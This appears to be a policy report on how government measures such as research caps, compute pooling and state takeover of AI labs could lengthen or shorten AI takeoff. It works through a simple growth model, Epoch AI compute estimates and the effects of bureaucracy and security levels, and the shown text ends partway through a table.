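# How government intervention would itself change the speed of AI takeoff

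## What would it mean for a government to change the speed of AI takeoff?

AI takeoff is the period when artificial intelligence goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. The idea rests on a feedback loop in which AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments, so a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. At some point the models may do that research with hardly any human help. Governments affect the speed of this process because they influence how many chips a company can run, what it may do with them and whom it competes against. Forecasts often treat the speed as a property of the technology instead, and then ask whether governments could keep up.

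This report measures takeoff as the number of months between two milestones taken from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Takeoff begins with the Automated Coder, which the *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. Such an AI may still lack what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Once AIs match the best human researcher in research taste too, they can improve themselves without human researchers. Takeoff ends with top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

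Other forecasters measure takeoff from a different starting point. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, counts the time up to a superhuman AI researcher as "timelines" and only the time after that as takeoff. Takeoff lengths from forecasts with different starting points therefore don't measure the same thing.

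### The start date and the length

A government could change when takeoff begins or how long it lasts, and it could change one without the other. If a state refuses power connections to new data centers years before anyone has built an Automated Coder, that milestone arrives later, but the takeoff that follows could still be slow or fast. If the state instead caps research from the day the Automated Coder arrives, takeoff begins on the same date but lasts longer.

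Delaying takeoff and slowing it can sometimes conflict. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, notes that intervening earlier gives more time before the Automated Coder and less time during takeoff. One reason to expect this is that chips can pile up while research is held back, and this compute overhang makes progress faster once research resumes. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, has some sympathy for a strong version of this idea, in which takeoff might be extremely fast if the Automated Coder comes late, because so much computing power will have accumulated. He offers this as a hunch that needs more work, and the group's own model gives the opposite correlation, with early arrival going with fast takeoff.

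### Why policy belongs inside the forecast

In the AI Futures Project's model, the speed of takeoff depends heavily on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which no law can change, and on how quickly AIs' research taste improves. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of the research speedup takes less time than the one before, even with no extra chips. With the group's median settings in late 2025, each doubling would have taken 20 percent longer than the last if taste were the only factor, though the doublings did get faster in 38 percent of the simulations.

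The same model, however, also takes computing power and human labor as inputs, and these depend on budgets, permits and company decisions. A forecast of takeoff speed therefore combines a technical relationship with an assumption about those inputs. If the assumption changes, so does the forecast number of months, even if the technology stays the same. A policy-dependent speed is thus a set of numbers, one for each course that governments might take, and a forecaster who reports only one of them is assuming a policy, perhaps without noticing.

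In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had never been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for government slowdowns, and that some of its forecasters had been assuming there would be none. It decided to forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* likewise leave out any intervention by the UK government, because officials are meant to use the scenarios to test policies. Both choices make sense for their purpose, but the results are misleading if read as predictions of what will happen.

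AI progress and government action affect each other, so one can't account for politics by simply subtracting a few months at the end. In *AI Nationalism* (2018), the investor Ian Hogarth predicted that progress in machine learning would create economic and military instability, that this would force governments to act, and that the resulting arms race could speed up AI development. The forum post *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* predicts that national security officials will react before elected politicians do, as visibly more capable systems make the stakes for the balance of power clearer.

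By 2026 the first half of the loop was easy to observe. Anthropic, a leading AI company, withheld its Mythos model from general release because of what it could do in cybersecurity. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published that June, reports that an executive order then set up early government access to new models, and that the government later directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a public version of a Mythos model. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. OpenAI, itself a developer, wrote in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic processes, and no single lab, should decide the pace of AI innovation.

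There is much less evidence about the second half of the loop, how intervention affects speed, and intervention could either speed up takeoff or slow it down. Very fast takeoffs are less likely than a technical forecast implies if governments respond to rapid progress by restraining it, and more likely if they respond by racing one another. Developers may also react to an intervention they expect, for instance by hurrying to finish before it happens.

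### A scale of interventions

Forms of government intervention can be ordered by how much control they give the state, with support at the low end. In 2018 Hogarth listed the actions that states take to advance their interests in AI, roughly from the most common to the least. Research funding is near the top, followed by measures such as direct investment in companies and large government purchases, then blocks on foreign takeovers, and finally nationalization. Leicht, in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, adds measures that matter more now that computing power is scarce, such as permits for data centers, help with their energy supply and coordination of private investment.

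Reporting and testing rules let the state see what companies are building. A 2023 US executive order required companies that trained large models to share safety test results with the government (*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). The softer June 2026 order rejected licensing and created a voluntary 30-day process for officials to examine a model before release. In September, six large AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. A company can comply with all of these measures without slowing its research. A regulator that wanted to change the speed of takeoff would also struggle to measure it. In comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating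 recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop that drives takeoff.

A government could limit AI research directly by capping the fraction of chips that go into building more capable models, forbidding companies to use their newest models as researchers, or ordering a pause. The AI Futures Project has proposed versions of all three.

Soft nationalization goes further. The state gains increasing control through contracts, equity stakes, security rules and powers over release, while the companies stay in private hands. The Cairo Review uses the term more broadly, to include reporting duties, and describes a likely path for the United States. The state first gains visibility, then a say over some deployments and training runs, and then classified development and priority access to chips and power. The companies would come to resemble defense contractors. President Trump's interest in public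 stakes in the leading AI companies also suggests movement in this direction. But power over release doesn't necessarily affect takeoff. The Fable 5 restriction kept a model from customers, but a company might still use a model internally when its customers can't.

The most extreme intervention is state takeover, in which a government takes ownership or operating command of frontier AI development. (The term never refers here to AI seizing power.) The Cairo Review describes this as a crisis option in the United States, because a seizure would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that no court could settle quickly, though it says a sudden jump in AI capability could change the politics.

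The scale ranks interventions by how much control the government takes, which is a poor predictor of how they affect the speed of takeoff. Data center permits involve very little control and probably make takeoff faster. A research cap involves more and makes it slower. A state takeover involves the most and could do either, depending on whether combining several companies' chips speeds up research more than running it through a government department slows it down.

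### A yardstick in months

Comparing such different measures takes a common unit. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a simple model that turns them into months. Capability, written F, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. The pace at which it grows equals research productivity times the square root of the computing power that goes into research:

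dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5

K is a company's total computing power, and x is its research share, the fraction of that power it uses to make more capable models. Research productivity, φ(F), is how much progress a given amount of research computing power yields. It depends on F because better models do better research. The exponent of 0.5 means returns diminish, so four times the computing power makes research only twice as fast.

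There are three further assumptions. First, computing power doubles every six months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, cites figures that put growth in the computing power used for training at about this rate since the early 2010s. Second, research on the same chips goes ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start. Third, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, meaning no regulation and a research share of 50 percent. At that speed, the company needs about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and about three more to finish.

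From this one can work out how long takeoff lasts at any other constant research share. Divide both sides of the equation by φ(F), and add up over the whole climb from 0 to 1. The left side is then a fixed quantity of research, which depends on the technology and is the same for a fast company and a slow one. The right side is the research effort accumulated by the time the company arrives. Since computing power doubles every six months, its square root doubles every twelve, and the effort accumulated after T months is proportional to √x × (2^(T/12) − 1). Setting this equal to its value on the full-speed path, where x is 0.50 and T is 18, gives the arrival time:

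T(x) = 12 × log₂(1 + √(0.50/x) × (2^1.5 − 1))

If the research share is halved from 50 to 25 percent, the square root becomes √2, about 1.41. Since 2^1.5 − 1 is about 1.83, the bracket comes to 3.59. Its base-2 logarithm is 1.84, and twelve times that is 22.1 months. Taking away half of a company's research chips therefore lengthens its takeoff by only about four months.

Diminishing returns explain part of this. Growth in chips explains the rest, because a slower company has more computing power by the time it reaches each later level of capability. Under the formula, doubling the takeoff period to 36 months would require cutting the research share to about 3.4 percent. Raising the share could not shorten takeoff much, since a company that put 95 percent of its chips into research would still need 14.6 months.

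The formula also shows how delaying the start of takeoff can shorten it. Suppose a rule delays the Automated Coder by a year while chips keep accumulating at the usual rate. The company then enters takeoff with four times the computing power and, if it uses half of its chips for research, completes it in about 11 months. Takeoff therefore ends only about five months late. Gan shows that the company would have to cut its research share from one half of its chips to one eighth to retrace the original path and finish a full year late.

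Gan calls these figures a scenario and says they are not estimates. The exponent, the doubling time and the tenfold gain in productivity are Gan's assumptions. The 18 months come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and stressed its uncertainty about takeoff speed. Some inputs used when the model is applied to risk also come from the group, including three frontier companies and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan reports that the group's published forecasts for the same stretch have medians between 9 and 18 months, but 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The group's own model mixes empirical data with what it calls "intuitive guesses".

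The finding that halving research has a small effect is more robust than the 18-month baseline. If the full-speed period stays at 18 months, halving the research share gives 20.6 months with an exponent of 0.25 and 23.4 months with an exponent of 1. It would give 25.5 months if the supply of chips stopped growing altogether. The model's assumption that progress is smooth and depends only on chips and research productivity is less reliable. A shortage of data, or a training run that takes months regardless of the number of chips, could make a policy's real effect quite different.

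### What a government can move

A government can change four things, the first of which is computing power per project. It can raise this through permits, energy and chip purchases, or by pooling the chips, staff and trade secrets of several companies in one project. Because the equation multiplies K by x, doubling a company's chips throughout takeoff has the same effect on speed as doubling its research share.

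The research share is the most direct target for a limit on research, because auditors could in principle check how a company uses its chips. Research productivity is harder to target. In Gan's model, φ(F) is a property of the technology, so assuming that policy can change it goes beyond the paper, but the assumption seems reasonable. Researchers get more out of the same chips if they learn a rival's trade secrets, and less if they have to wait weeks for a security clearance or may only use last year's model.

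The number of rivals affects the equation indirectly, through the research share. A company that fears losing its lead has a reason to put more of its chips into research and fewer into serving customers. A state takeover that merged several companies would give the new project more chips and, if no foreign rival were close behind, less reason to hurry.

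## How much faster could pooled chips, staff and secrets make AI progress?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power such a program could gather.

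### Epoch AI's estimate

Berg and Ho assume that the US government starts the project, that it combines private AI resources, and that spending reaches the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. That share was 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project, or about $122 billion a year in today's economy, and 0.8 percent for Apollo, or about $244 billion. They take funding and political support for granted and ask what the physical limits would be.

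They estimate the size of the training run in two ways. The first assumes that the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, four-fifths of it on hardware, and that each year's dollar buys 30 percent more computing power than the last. If all of those chips work on a single training run for 100 days, at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, they perform about 1.2×10²⁹ operations. The second assumes that Nvidia's revenue keeps growing on trend and that one project gets most of the chips in the United States. By the end of 2027, the project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. A 100-day run on those chips would perform about 3×10²⁹ operations.

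The headline figure of 2×10²⁹ lies between the two. It is about 500 times the compute used in the largest training run of mid-2025 and 10,000 times that used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Berg and Ho estimate that a run of this size would be about two years ahead of the existing trend.

The chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Power plants of over 3 gigawatts have taken about five years to build. But energy companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and Berg and Ho think the government could get enough of it built in one place for around $8 billion. They conclude that chips would run short before electricity did.

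The two years are the combined effect of higher spending, faster power construction and pooling. The estimate for pooling alone is smaller, roughly one year of progress in scale. If the government merely consolidated what the companies already had, the largest project would have four to five times as much computing power as before, and the computing power used in the largest training runs has been growing by about that factor every year.

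### The estimate at the end of 2026

The spending assumption is already out of date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, equal to about 3 percent of US GDP and four times the Apollo figure. Private companies reached this level of spending without a national project.

They have probably bought the chips too. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, or the equivalent of about 14 million H100s. The world's stock tripled in 2025. If these companies' holdings at least doubled in 2026, together they now own more than the 27 million that Berg and Ho expected a national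 project to have a year from now.

Training runs haven't grown to match. The largest run in Epoch AI's database is Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ operations. Two forum discussions give higher but less certain estimates. *My picture of the present in AI* puts Anthropic's Mythos at about 10²⁷, and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts a 2026 model, probably Mythos 5, at 1.3×10²⁷. A run of 2×10²⁹ would be at least 150 times larger than any of these, and ten times larger than the second discussion's forecast for 2028.

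One reason for the gap is that companies use their chips for many things at once. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a single frontier training run uses about 2.5 percent of the world's installed capacity. By Berg and Ho's method, if OpenAI had used its chips at the end of 2025 for nothing else, they could have completed a run of more than 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, at least twenty times the size of Grok 4's training run. But OpenAI had customers to serve and experiments to run, and a national project would need to run experiments too. It is therefore better to read 2×10²⁹ operations as an upper limit on one run than as a forecast of what a sensible project would do. A good part of the jump comes from concentrating chips on one run, which a company could partly do by itself.

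The estimate for pooling alone holds up better. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025, again in H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. Together they had 6.1 million, which is 3.5 times OpenAI's total and about five times Anthropic's. The gain from pooling therefore depends on which company would otherwise have led. These numbers are rough, particularly for Google DeepMind, whose true figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million.

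A government could also take chips that the frontier developers don't use. At the end of 2025, the five big American owners together held six to eight times OpenAI's total, depending on how many of the chips sold were already running. Those chips also run advertising systems and serve cloud customers, who would lose access to them.

The gain from pooling shrinks if the market concentrates by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the rest of the industry. In a simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Within five years they would have about 80 percent. If they were equal in size, merging them would only double the computing power each had before.

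### What the state could still add

An Apollo-sized budget is small next to the whole industry's spending, but it is about five times the $50 billion that OpenAI committed to computing power for 2026, so it could transform one project. However, the project would be bidding for the same chips as everyone else, so some of the money would go into higher prices rather than more chips. The market was so tight that the hourly price of renting chips rose by about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May.

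Unlike a private buyer, the federal government can skip the queue for chips, because the Defense Production Act lets it require companies to fill its orders first. Berg and Ho note that the government invoked the act over 100 times during the COVID pandemic, and that the Manhattan Project used a similar priority rating to get its materials. A priority order moves chips from one buyer to another without increasing the supply, at least in the short run. There are plenty to move, since the five leading developers together use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

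Electricity looks like a harder problem than it did in 2025. The largest data center in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) has just over 1 gigawatt for its computing hardware. A 7.4-gigawatt site would be about three times as big as the largest one planned, which will have about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. Even 7.4 gigawatts may be too low. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 had 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 29 gigawatts, and two years of the efficiency gains that Berg and Ho assume would reduce that only to about 15 gigawatts. The gap between 15 and 7.4 gigawatts probably comes from their assumption of 40 percent utilization, because chips waiting for data still draw a lot of power.

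The project could spread a training run over several sites. Berg and Ho chose a single site because it is the hardest case. The five largest planned data centers will have about 9 gigawatts combined by 2028. Using several sites would make it easier to get enough power, but would require fast connections between them and software that can work over the distance.

A government could help with all of this by speeding up permits and giving the project's turbines and transformers priority at the factory. Berg and Ho also suggest it could requisition electricity from plants near the big sites at Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania. Bringing the planned capacity at each up to 7.4 gigawatts would take about 2 percent of generating capacity in Texas or 6 percent in Pennsylvania. Taking power from existing users would probably meet more resistance than speeding up the project's permits and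 equipment orders.

Existing federal programs do very little pooling of this kind. The best known is the Genesis Mission, which the US government launched in November 2025. Penn State, which has several of its projects, describes it as a platform for scientific discovery that combines AI, supercomputers, quantum systems and scientific instruments. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. The department's fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), also mentions billions of dollars in partnerships with private companies.

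The Genesis Mission's public funding is modest by the industry's standards. One of the department's funding announcements was for $293 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*), and at that rate it spends $293 million in about three days. The mission's director, Darío Gil, has been asking Congress for more money for months (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). He has also had to deny diverting other research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Genesis gives scientists better tools and may produce important discoveries, but it doesn't put rival developers' chips under one command.

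### Pooling in months of takeoff

Berg and Ho measure how much sooner a training run of a given size could happen, not how much shorter takeoff would be. The arrival-time formula from Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much shorter. Suppose a pooled project enters takeoff with four times the computing power of a single company and nothing else in the model changes. This halves the 1.83 inside the formula's bracket to 0.91, and takeoff lasts 11.2 months instead of 18. The result is the same as for the company that entered takeoff a year late with a year's extra chips.

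Like the model's other results, this is an illustration and not a forecast, and it also assumes that the merger itself costs no time. The same calculation for other amounts of computing power gives:

| Computing power from the start, relative to one company | What it could correspond to | Takeoff period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One company alone | 18 months |
| 2 | A merger of two equal companies | 14.4 months |
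| 3.5 | Five leading developers pooled, relative to OpenAI | 11.8 months |
| 4 | Low end of Berg and Ho's range for pooling | 11.2 months |
| 5 | High end of that range, or the five developers relative to Anthropic | 10.3 months |
| 8 | Nearly all AI chips of the five big American owners | 8.6 months |

The first merger helps the most. Joining two equal companies saves 3.6 months, while going from four times the computing power to eight saves only another 2.6 months. A government could therefore get much of the acceleration without taking over the whole industry.

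Four times the computing power equals a year's growth in chips, but it saves only about seven months, because the single company does research throughout that year and ends it with four times the chips it started with.

The result depends heavily on how quickly returns to computing power diminish. If the model's exponent is 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the baseline stays at 18 months, the pooled project takes 13.6 months. If the exponent is 1, meaning returns don't diminish, it takes 8.8 months.

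The assumption about chip growth matters less. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, which matches the model's assumption that it doubles every six months. A project that had absorbed its rivals couldn't keep growing by taking a larger share of the market, so it would depend more on how many chips the world produces. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. If the pooled project's chips grew at that pace, takeoff would last 12.4 months instead of 11.2.

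A government project could also stop serving customers. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between customers and research in 2025, which fits the model's 50 percent research share. If a project with four times the computing power raised that share to 95 percent, it would finish in 8.8 months. But it would lose the revenue that pays for much of the chip supply, so the state would have to replace that money.

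### Limits that more chips don't remove

Berg and Ho point out that some steps have to happen one after another. Before a very large training run, developers do a series of smaller ones to find out whether their methods still work at greater scale, and each depends on the results of the one before. Berg and Ho suggest this is part of why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. These delays matter more in a shorter takeoff because fewer steps fit into it. An 11-month takeoff has room for only three 100-day training runs in a row, however many chips the project has. More chips would let it run more experiments side by side, but that helps only when the experiments don't depend on each other.

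The chips aren't interchangeable either. The leading developers rely on Nvidia's processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which need different software and sit in different data centers. A pooled project could immediately give each kind of chip separate work, but getting them all to work on one model would take longer. The five developers' 6.1 million H100-equivalents would therefore be less useful, at least at first, than the same number at a single company.

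The other major caveat is that most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. A war over the island could persuade a government to start a national project and also cut off Nvidia's supply. If the number of chips stopped growing on the first day of takeoff, the formula implies that a single company would need almost 32 months to finish, while a project with four times as many chips would need about 16. Pooling would thus roughly make up for a complete halt in new chips, provided that the existing data centers were unharmed, but it would keep progress near its old speed rather than produce a sudden leap.

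### Staff and secrets

Chips are the easiest part of pooling to count, but sharing secrets may speed up progress sooner. One company can pass a training method to another in an afternoon. Companies publish far fewer of their methods than they did a few years ago, so each probably knows useful things that its rivals don't, and each has spent computing power rediscovering what its rivals already knew.

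Sharing methods would produce a single jump in progress when every team learned what the others had found, then a lasting gain because the merged project would no longer run the same experiment in several places. The more the companies' research overlaps, the smaller the jump and the larger the lasting gain. It seems possible that they have mostly made the same discoveries, since their models are close in ability. If so, the teams would learn little from each other at the merger but would avoid a lot of duplicated work afterwards.

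Gan's model doesn't help estimate how much pooling would speed up progress. In its open-source case, all companies publish their findings at once, but the shared frontier then advances according to their average research share, so companies that share everything go no faster than one of them would alone. Gan makes this assumption to isolate incentives, but it rules out the speedup a government would hope for from pooling.

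Suppose that shared secrets made research 20 percent more productive throughout takeoff, on top of four times the computing power. The period would fall from 11.2 months to 9.8. Because chips have diminishing returns, a 20 percent gain in productivity does as much as 44 percent more computing power, so secrets are valuable even if their direct effect is modest. The 20 percent is only an example, and there is little evidence for choosing a better number.

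Merging staff would matter most early on. Extra programmers add nothing once there is an Automated Coder, but it may still lack research taste, and a merged project would have the best people from every company to choose its experiments. The first half of the climb in capability takes up most of the takeoff period, so human judgment could stay useful for a long time. Once the AIs' own taste catches up, the size of the human team matters little. The model has no term for staff, so its estimates leave out these effects.

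### Aschenbrenner's case for a single project

The best-known argument for combining all three comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that some form of government project will exist by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The project might be a joint venture between the AI companies, the cloud providers and the state, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and he doesn't expect the researchers to become government employees. It would still count as a state takeover in the sense used here, because the government would be in charge of the work.

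Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to bring together their best scientists and use every available chip to stay ahead of China, but his argument rests at least as much on security and control as on speed. He thinks that no private company can protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that a stolen model would give away the lead built with all those chips. He also argues that no chief executive should have sole command of something as powerful as superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans.

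The project is also supposed to be able to slow down. Competing companies may be unable to pause for safety even if they want to, whereas a merged project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to pause. Aschenbrenner gives the example of delaying a training run by three months because the safety measurements look ambiguous. In the illustration above, one such delay could use up almost half of the seven months that pooling saves. Someone could therefore support the project because it allows faster progress or because it allows more caution, but each month used for caution reduces the time saved by a month.

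The weakest part of the case is the claim that such a project is inevitable. Governments buy jet engines and electricity from private companies without taking over those industries, and AI might likewise be a general input that the military adapts for its own secret uses. In that case the state could get what it needs through contracts. The argument for a merger is stronger if the most capable model is itself the decisive weapon, or if a few months' lead would settle the contest with China.

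Aschenbrenner expects the government to start late and clumsily, as the Manhattan Project did. The physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, after months of waiting. British officials concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the full American effort began only that December. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had pushed for the project from the start, believed that the authorities' slowness delayed it by at least a year. In the example with four times the computing power, a delay of that length would cancel the gain from pooling. If the merger halted all research for a year while chips kept accumulating, the project would finish after 18.5 months, slightly later than a single company working alone.

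## How much would bureaucracy and security rules slow a government project?

A state takeover could lose the time that pooling saves by starting late, or by getting less research out of its chips once it is running. Research output could fall because decisions take longer, good researchers leave or security rules stop colleagues from talking to each other. All three lower research productivity in Gan's equation.

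### How large the loss would have to be

Since four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research, halving research productivity cancels the gain. In general, a project with k times the chips of a single company breaks even when its research productivity falls to 1/√k of that company's. A merger of two equal companies breaks even if its productivity falls by 29 percent, and a project with eight times the chips breaks even if its productivity falls by 65 percent.

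| Loss of research productivity | Takeoff period with twice the chips | With four times the chips | With eight times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 months | 11.2 months | 8.6 months |
| 10 percent | 15.4 months | 12.1 months | 9.4 months |
| 25 percent | 17.3 months | 13.8 months | 10.8 months |
| 50 percent | 22.1 months | 18 months | 14.4 months |
| 75 percent | 31.5 months | 26.6 months | 22.1 months |

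The break-even point depends on how fast returns to computing power diminish. A loss of 29 percent would cancel the fourfold gain if the exponent were 0.25 instead of 0.5, while it would take a loss of 75 percent if the exponent were 1.

A loss of half sounds extreme, but separate losses multiply. Four unrelated problems that each cost 16 percent would be enough.

The merger could also interrupt research. Each company has its own training software, data and internal tools, and engineers would have to choose between them or make them work together. If this stopped all research for six months while chips kept accumulating, a further productivity loss of 35 percent would be enough to cancel the gain from having four times the chips. The project could avoid much of the interruption by leaving the teams on their old systems at first, though it would then get less from pooling. An Automated Coder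 should also make the conversion much faster than today.

### Approvals and management

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* illustrates how many approvals a cautious project might need. Its proposals include a board that could block the training of a new model, and checkpoints where staff must make a positive case for safety before continuing. Technical teams would also report to the leadership at regular intervals and whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. That factor is two in OpenAI's own safety framework, four in Anthropic's and six in Google DeepMind's.

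Reviews like these would come often. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), puts the gain from better algorithms at roughly threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. If computing power also quadruples every year, effective compute doubles about every three months. An 18-month takeoff would then include at least five reviews under OpenAI's factor, and more if AI sped up the work on algorithms. But a two-week review of one training run doesn't have to stop other experiments, so five reviews might delay the project by only a few weeks. The delay would be much longer if routine decisions about hiring, purchases and experiments also needed approval from above.

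Weak management could slow a government project more than formal approvals. A developer's speed depends on thousands of small choices about whom to promote, which experiments to run and how to fix a failing training run. When several companies compete, the best-run one determines how fast AI advances, so merging them could slow progress if the merged project is managed less well than the best of them was.

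The chip figures for the end of 2025 suggest how much this might matter. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power but kept pace with it. By Gan's equation, this would have required about 21 percent higher research productivity, assuming that both companies used the same share of their chips for research. If the standard deviation of research productivity among five companies were 20 percent, the best could be expected to be about 23 percent above the average, and a merged project with average management would be 19 percent less productive than the best company. This estimate is plausible but rough, since it rests on a single comparison.

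Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, is more worried about politics. He notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. An AI project could face similar pressure to keep a data center in a politically important district or a research team with supporters in Congress.

### Fewer independent bets

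Thierer mainly argues that markets discover what works by letting competing firms try different ideas, so nobody has to know in advance which will succeed. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago, and an official choosing winners would probably have missed them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) also lists reduced innovation, along with bureaucracy, among the reasons centralizing might slow the United States down.

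Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project is the best-known example of a government backing the wrong computing technology. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982, brought in researchers from the country's big electronics companies, and spent about $400 million over ten years. The aim was to build intelligent machines from specialized parallel hardware running logic programs. The researchers built working machines, but by the time they finished, ordinary commercial computers had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted specialized ones. The ministry gave the software away in 1992.

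The parallel with AI is that the project committed to one approach while well-funded private rivals were improving another. But the project started behind the industry leaders and tried to leapfrog them, whereas an American takeover would absorb the leaders, along with methods that already work.

The same ministry had more success with an earlier project. From 1976 to 1980 it organized five rival companies to work out how to make denser chips, and Japanese firms dominated the memory chip market in the 1980s. Historians disagree about how much credit the project deserves. Its goal was clear, however, and everyone knew roughly how to reach it. State direction may therefore slow a project less if takeoff mostly requires larger versions of known methods than if it requires new ideas.

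A single project can also try several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project pursued three ways of enriching uranium and also built reactors to make plutonium. When scientists at Los Alamos found in 1944 that a gun-type plutonium bomb would not work, they could switch to an implosion design because a small group had been working on it since the previous year. An AI project could likewise keep several teams with different methods and give each its own chips. This would preserve some of the variety. However, one leadership would still decide when to end each effort, and the teams would duplicate some of the work that pooling was supposed to eliminate.

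### Losing researchers

The strictest clearance rules would exclude much of the current workforce. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, interviewed more than 100 specialists about how a national project could work. A senior researcher at a leading American company said that "well over 50%" of its researchers were born abroad and that a fairly high share of the staff were Chinese nationals. National security professionals said the process for granting Top Secret clearances is too slow and overlooks useful information. Harris and Harris propose speeding up the process and expanding an existing program that lets US national laboratories give foreigners limited access to classified work.

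Wartime officials found ways around similar problems. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. Security officers didn't want to clear J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, because of his communist associations, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered them to. A government in a hurry can waive its own rules, but it then gives up some of the security that may have been its reason for taking over.

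Other researchers might refuse to join. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and the company decided not to renew it. Only about a dozen people reportedly resigned. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Merging all the leading companies would remove the obvious alternative employers. That might keep more people in the project, but it wouldn't make them work hard.

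It is hard to estimate how much losing staff would slow research. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, thinks that computing power for experiments may be the main driver of progress in algorithms. He thinks its growth has mattered more than growth in staff in recent years, partly because adding people to a research effort soon stops making it faster. If he is right, a project with researchers from five companies could lose many of them without slowing down much. But clearance rules would exclude some of the best researchers, and the best also find it easiest to leave.

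### What the security levels demand

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to research methods and described how each level would affect daily work.

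| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures for model weights | Effect on work when applied to research methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Passwords with a second login step, encrypted disks | Minimal |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate efforts | All copies on a few monitored servers | Minimal |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for reaching the weights, a program against insider threats | Noticeable |
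| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Likely to reshape the organization |
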